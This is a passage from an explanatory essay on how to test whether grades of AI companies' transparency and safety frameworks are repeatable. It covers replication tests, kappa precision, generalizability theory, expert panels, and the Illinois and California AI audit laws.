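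The 2025 FMTI contains a mild example of companies adapting to a rubric. Almost every disclosure from IBM, the top scorer, followed the format of the samples the team had given companies. Wan and colleagues don't suggest that IBM did anything wrong, and similar answers make companies easier to compare. But the AI agent's instructions also contained a sample disclosure, and an LLM grader with such instructions might reward an answer for resembling the sample even if the answer contained less information.

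A grading project could test for this by rewriting real disclosures in two ways. One version would keep all the facts but use plain, disorganised prose. The other would remove important facts, such as the number of outside testers and how long they had, but keep the headings, technical vocabulary and confident tone. If the second version got the better label, the grader would be giving more weight to style than to disclosure.

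## What would a grading project have to do to show that its grades are repeatable?

A project would need to have an outside team repeat its grading without seeing the original scores, then publish how often the two sets of scores matched. None of the projects described so far seems to have done this. The FMTI comes closest, because two people score every item, but both belong to the team that wrote the indicators and read the same evidence. Regrading about 200 items, rather than a whole index, would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

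### Running a replication test

The project starts by saving the companies' entire websites on a fixed date, so that both teams grade the same text. It should save more than the documents it considers relevant, because finding the relevant documents is part of the test. Pages on other sites, such as a testing organisation's account of its work, are harder to save because nobody knows in advance which ones matter. The teams can look for those in a public web archive, though some will be missing.

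Next, the project writes down its decision rules. According to Wan and colleagues, each FMTI indicator has a name, a brief definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a disclosure that does. An outside team would also need examples that narrowly fail, such as AI21 Labs' statement about who uses the internet, which did not earn the point for data creators in 2024. If outsiders can reproduce the scores from the written rules alone, the scores don't depend on the original team's unwritten habits. The FMTI's advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed the 2025 indicators, which helps check whether the indicators make sense but doesn't show whether outsiders would apply them in the same way.

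Both teams then practise on companies that are not in the test, compare their scores and fix unclear rules. After that, nobody changes the rules, because refining them on the test companies would inflate agreement. The 2025 FMTI team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, so some of the other ten could have been used for practice.

The outside team should not have helped write the rubric and should have no ties to the companies. Avoiding such ties can be hard because people move between research and industry. Kevin Klyman, one of the 2025 FMTI's main contributors, joined Google in October 2025. The scores were final by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

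Each team searches the saved pages on its own, records the passages it relied on and scores every item. It deposits its scores with a third party before seeing the other team's, so that nobody can change a score later or count only the disagreements that remain after discussion. Any company responses have to come after that, because they would change the evidence.

Comparing the deposited scores shows how reproducible the grades are, but not why the teams disagreed. To find out, the teams can pool the passages they found and score the items again, still without discussion. Suppose they disagreed on 40 of 200 items at first (80% agreement) and on 22 after pooling (89%). Roughly 18 disagreements then came from missed evidence and 22 from different readings of the same evidence. A few scores will also change because raters are inconsistent. The teams can estimate how many from score changes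 on items where they had already found the same passages.

The project should report agreement for each indicator if it has enough data, because a good overall rate can hide a few very unclear indicators. With 13 companies, each indicator produces only 13 pairs of scores. If every indicator had a true disagreement rate of 10.6%, the overall rate in the 2025 FMTI, about four of the 100 indicators would produce four or more disagreements by chance. A project that found 12 such indicators could reasonably conclude that most of them were ambiguous. A test of 200 items is too small for this analysis on an index with 100 indicators, since each indicator would appear only twice. It could instead compare agreement on presence indicators with agreement on adequacy indicators.

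Finally, the project publishes the rules, the passages and both teams' original scores. Before the test begins, it should commit to publishing them and to using one agreement coefficient, so that it can't drop a bad result.

### How many items does the test need?

The number of items determines how precisely the test can measure kappa. With the 2023 FMTI's observed agreement of 0.852 and chance agreement of 0.551, the standard-error formula used earlier gives these margins for a 95% interval:

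| Items scored by both teams | Margin if items are independent | Margin if one company's items have a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.22 | ±0.24 |
| 200 | ±0.11 | ±0.15 |
| 500 | ±0.07 | ±0.13 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | ±0.12 |

For 200 items, for example, the calculation is 1.96 × √(0.852 × 0.148 / 200) / 0.449 = 0.11. The last column assumes the items are split equally among ten companies.

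If disagreements cluster by company, scoring 1,000 items instead of 200 would take five times the work and reduce the margin only from 0.15 to 0.12. Adding companies would help more. Drawing the 200 items from 20 companies instead of 10 would reduce the margin to 0.13, about the same as scoring 500 items from 10 companies. Disagreements can also cluster by indicator, so the 200 items should cover as many indicators as possible.

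Suppose the teams get a kappa of 0.67 on 200 items. With a margin of 0.15, the true value could be from 0.52 to 0.82. That would rule out the possibility that outsiders agree with the project little more often than chance, but it would not show that kappa is above 0.60. If kappa were 0.80, the margin would shrink to about 0.12, and the project could claim a kappa above 0.60.

A project that already scores every item would need only the outside team's time and its own time for the practice round and the second scoring. If I guess half an hour to find the evidence and score each item, the outside team would need 100 hours for 200 items and 500 hours for 1,000. The 2025 FMTI took its team a year, so the 200-item test would add little work. Finding qualified outside scorers may be harder than paying them, because adequacy indicators often require expertise that few people outside the projects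 and companies have.

### Should a project add raters or indicators?

Kappa combines every kind of disagreement into one number, so it doesn't help a project decide what to improve. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, splits the variation in scores by source. Several raters score every company on every indicator, and an analysis of variance then estimates how much each source contributes.

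| Source of variation | What it means | What reduces its effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Some companies disclose more overall | Nothing: the grade is meant to measure this |
| Indicator | Some points are harder to earn | No effect on the ranking |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter overall | No effect if the same raters score every company |
| Indicator and rater | Raters interpret an indicator differently for every company | No effect if the same raters score every company |
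| Company and indicator | Companies disclose different things | More indicators |
| Company and rater | A rater is stricter with some companies than with others | More raters |
| Everything else | Slips and one-off judgments | More of either |

If the same raters score every company, only the last three rows can put companies in the wrong order. The variance of the error in a company's average mark is

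error variance = CI / nᵢ + CR / nᵣ + E / (nᵢ × nᵣ)

where CI, CR and E are the variances in those three rows, nᵢ is the number of indicators and nᵣ is the number of raters. The square root, multiplied by 100, is the typical error in points on a 100-point index.

Suppose CI is 0.09 and E is 0.06, which are invented values but plausible for the first FMTI. When two raters disagree on 14.8% of yes-or-no marks, the variance that comes from raters is half of that, 0.074, and E would probably make up most of it. The table shows the typical error for three sizes of CR. Each size is given as how far a single rater's leniency towards a particular company usually moves that company's total.

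| Effect of a rater's leniency | One rater, 100 indicators | Two raters, 100 indicators | One rater, 200 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 points | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 6 points | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

A project with one rater and 100 indicators can double its number of marks by adding either a second rater or another 100 indicators. It should add indicators if raters treat all companies alike, but add raters if they are often lenient towards particular companies.

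The answer also depends on what the project claims to measure. If its 100 indicators are the complete definition of transparency, a company that discloses exactly those 100 things deserves its high score, and CI isn't part of the error. Adding a second rater then reduces the error at least as much as doubling the indicators. If the indicators are a sample of the many the project could have chosen, CI is part of the error. The FMTI team replaced or changed most of its indicators in 2025, which suggests they are closer to a sample.

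Two raters are enough for the replication test, but they provide only one comparison, which is too few to estimate how much raters differ in overall strictness. To estimate how much higher or lower an outside team's scores might be overall, a project should have at least five people score the same subset of items.

FLI could privately run a version of this study with domains in place of indicators, and publish only the size of each component.

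### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Some questions about a safety framework are too broad to turn into yes-or-no items. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven such broad criteria, supported by 21 indicators, which graders could apply through surveys, Delphi studies or audits.

| Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
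| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | 4 |
| Feasibility | How hard is it to meet the commitments? | 3 |
| Compliance | Is the company likely to meet them? | 4 |
| Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have enough resources and autonomy? | 2 |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
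| External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and how the company applies it? | 2 |

Graders grade a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), including E, using the indicators as a guide. Each letter's definition covers how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. For a B, the effort "appears commensurate with the stakes", and for a C it falls just short. Two graders could agree about everything in a framework and still give different letters because one thinks AI is more dangerous than the other does.

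Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may score inconsistently and that the middle letter grades are hard to tell apart. They illustrate the rubric with five hypothetical frameworks and don't report an agreement rate. A practice round would probably help graders find ambiguities in the rubric. For example, under the overview, graders would judge both "clarity" and "comprehensiveness" by whether the company describes its commitments comprehensively. The fuller description explains that clarity is about precise and consistent language, but a grader who used only the overview would judge the same thing twice.

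"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" advises against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A on everything else. If an overall grade is needed, the paper suggests multiplying the scores for the rubric's three categories: effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplying penalises a serious weakness, but it can magnify disagreement between graders. For example, if grades are scored from 5 for an A to 0 for an F, two graders might both give an A in two categories, while one gives an E and the other an F in the third. Their products would be 25 and 0 out of a possible 125, while their averages would be 3.7 and 3.3 out of 5.

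A survey measures disagreement by having independent experts grade each framework separately. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 experts, though they doubt that a very large sample will often be possible. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one expert's reliability is 0.3, the average of 20 has a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for seven. The researchers can then report how much the grades varied as well as the average. FLI publishes only the average, so readers can't see how much its graders disagreed.

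**Delphi studies** reduce disagreement between graders. Experts first grade the frameworks in a survey, then see the group's results and anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their grades. The organisers can repeat this until the experts agree, although Alaga and colleagues don't consider consensus strictly necessary. Discussion can make grades more accurate if, for example, someone points out a passage that the others missed. But Alaga and colleagues warn that experts may move towards "leading" members of the group instead of the strongest arguments.

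Experts can converge without learning anything. In the earlier example of a seven-person panel, where a single reviewer's reliability was 0.50, suppose each reviewer sees the panel's average and moves their grade halfway towards it. The standard deviation between reviewers falls from 0.6 grade points to 0.3, and the apparent reliability of a single reviewer rises to 0.80. The panel's average hasn't changed, so it is no closer to the truth, and a different panel would disagree with it as much as before.

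A project can guard against this by publishing the grades assigned before discussion and calculating agreement from those. It could also run two panels with no contact between them. If both panels reach similar grades, the evidence probably persuaded them. If each panel agrees internally but their grades differ, group pressure or an influential member probably explains some of the agreement within each panel. The same test would work for the FMTI's reconciliation step, with two pairs of scorers instead of two panels.

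Audits usually don't show whether graders would disagree, because there is normally only one auditor or team and nobody else can see the evidence. Auditors may interview staff, examine financial documents and watch safety tests, but they will probably have to sign confidentiality agreements. Alaga and colleagues think audits are particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. This makes sense, because outsiders can rarely tell from a published framework whether safety staff have enough money or can resist pressure from a product team. An audit may therefore produce a more accurate grade than a survey but give readers less reason to believe that another grader would agree. Two auditors with the same access could measure their disagreement, but the company would have to go through the process twice.

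### Can agreement cost too much?

A project can nearly always raise agreement by narrowing an indicator. One indicator for empowerment is whether the people who implement a framework have sufficient autonomy, and graders will disagree about what is sufficient. They would almost always agree about whether the framework names someone who can block a release. But a company could meet the narrower indicator by naming someone its executives routinely overrule.

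A formula from psychology helps to weigh this trade-off. A score's correlation with what it is supposed to measure equals the correlation a perfectly consistent version would have, multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. Suppose a perfectly consistent judgment of autonomy would have a correlation of 0.7 with how well a company actually manages risk, but one grader's reliability is only 0.5. The grader's score then has a correlation of 0.7 × √0.5 = 0.49. If the narrow indicator has a reliability of 0.95 but a perfectly consistent version would have a correlation of only 0.4, its score has a correlation of 0.4 × √0.95 = 0.39. In this example, the broad question is the better measure, even though graders disagree about it far more often.

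Averaging four graders would raise the broad question's reliability to 0.8 and its correlation with how well AI companies manage risk to 0.63. It would barely improve the narrow indicator, because inconsistency isn't that indicator's main problem. If the broad question's correlation were only 0.5 with perfectly consistent graders, the narrow indicator would correlate better (0.39) than a single grader's judgment (0.35) but worse than the average of four (0.45). Nobody knows the real values, because there is no independent measure of how well AI companies manage risk.

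Alaga and colleagues call the difficulty of measuring their criteria "partly a feature rather than a bug", since it may be hard to specify exactly what a good framework contains, but they also encourage others to develop indicators that are easier to assess. A sensible compromise is to use narrow indicators for facts, such as whether a company publishes its test results, and several independent graders for judgments, such as whether its safety margins are adequate. The project should report agreement on facts and judgments separately, so that easy factual items don't make the difficult judgments look more repeatable than they are.

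### Will the law require auditors to agree?

Illinois and California have passed laws on AI audits, but neither Illinois's audit rules nor California's rules for auditors require different auditors to reach consistent findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check companies against their own standards, and that New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act.

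The auditor must make a broad judgment about whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that when the bill was in committee, the technology trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. TechNet represents companies that would prefer less regulation, but it has a point about consistency. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and few such standards exist for deciding whether a company's safety measures match its promises.

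Illinois requires auditors to describe their methodology and the kinds of information they reviewed, and companies must publish the report with redactions, which would help an outsider understand how the auditor reached a verdict. However, companies may forbid auditors to take notes or remove copies, so a second auditor might not be able to see the same evidence. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor's verdict does not lead to a penalty automatically, because the state's attorney general has to win it in court.

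California's rules focus on the auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), which became law in September, requires the state to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit whether AI companies' internal controls comply with state law. Auditors must explain the basis for any claims they make about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their methods. This is the closest either law comes to requiring consistency, but it doesn't apply to auditors who make no such claims, and auditors may redact trade secrets from the explanation. They must also keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, so a later reviewer would have more material to examine than in Illinois.

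A consistency rule could still come later. AB 1405 allows the state agency that runs the registry to adopt further standards for auditors' competence and professional conduct. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to act by 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", and to set up working groups to help identify standards.

Regulators could test auditors' consistency without giving a second auditor access to any company's secrets. They could write a framework, internal records and test results for a fictional company, include some violations, and have every auditor audit the company. Organisers of quality schemes for medical laboratories similarly send identical samples to many laboratories and compare the results. Auditors would probably be more careful with a test case than with an ordinary client, so they might agree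 less often in real audits.
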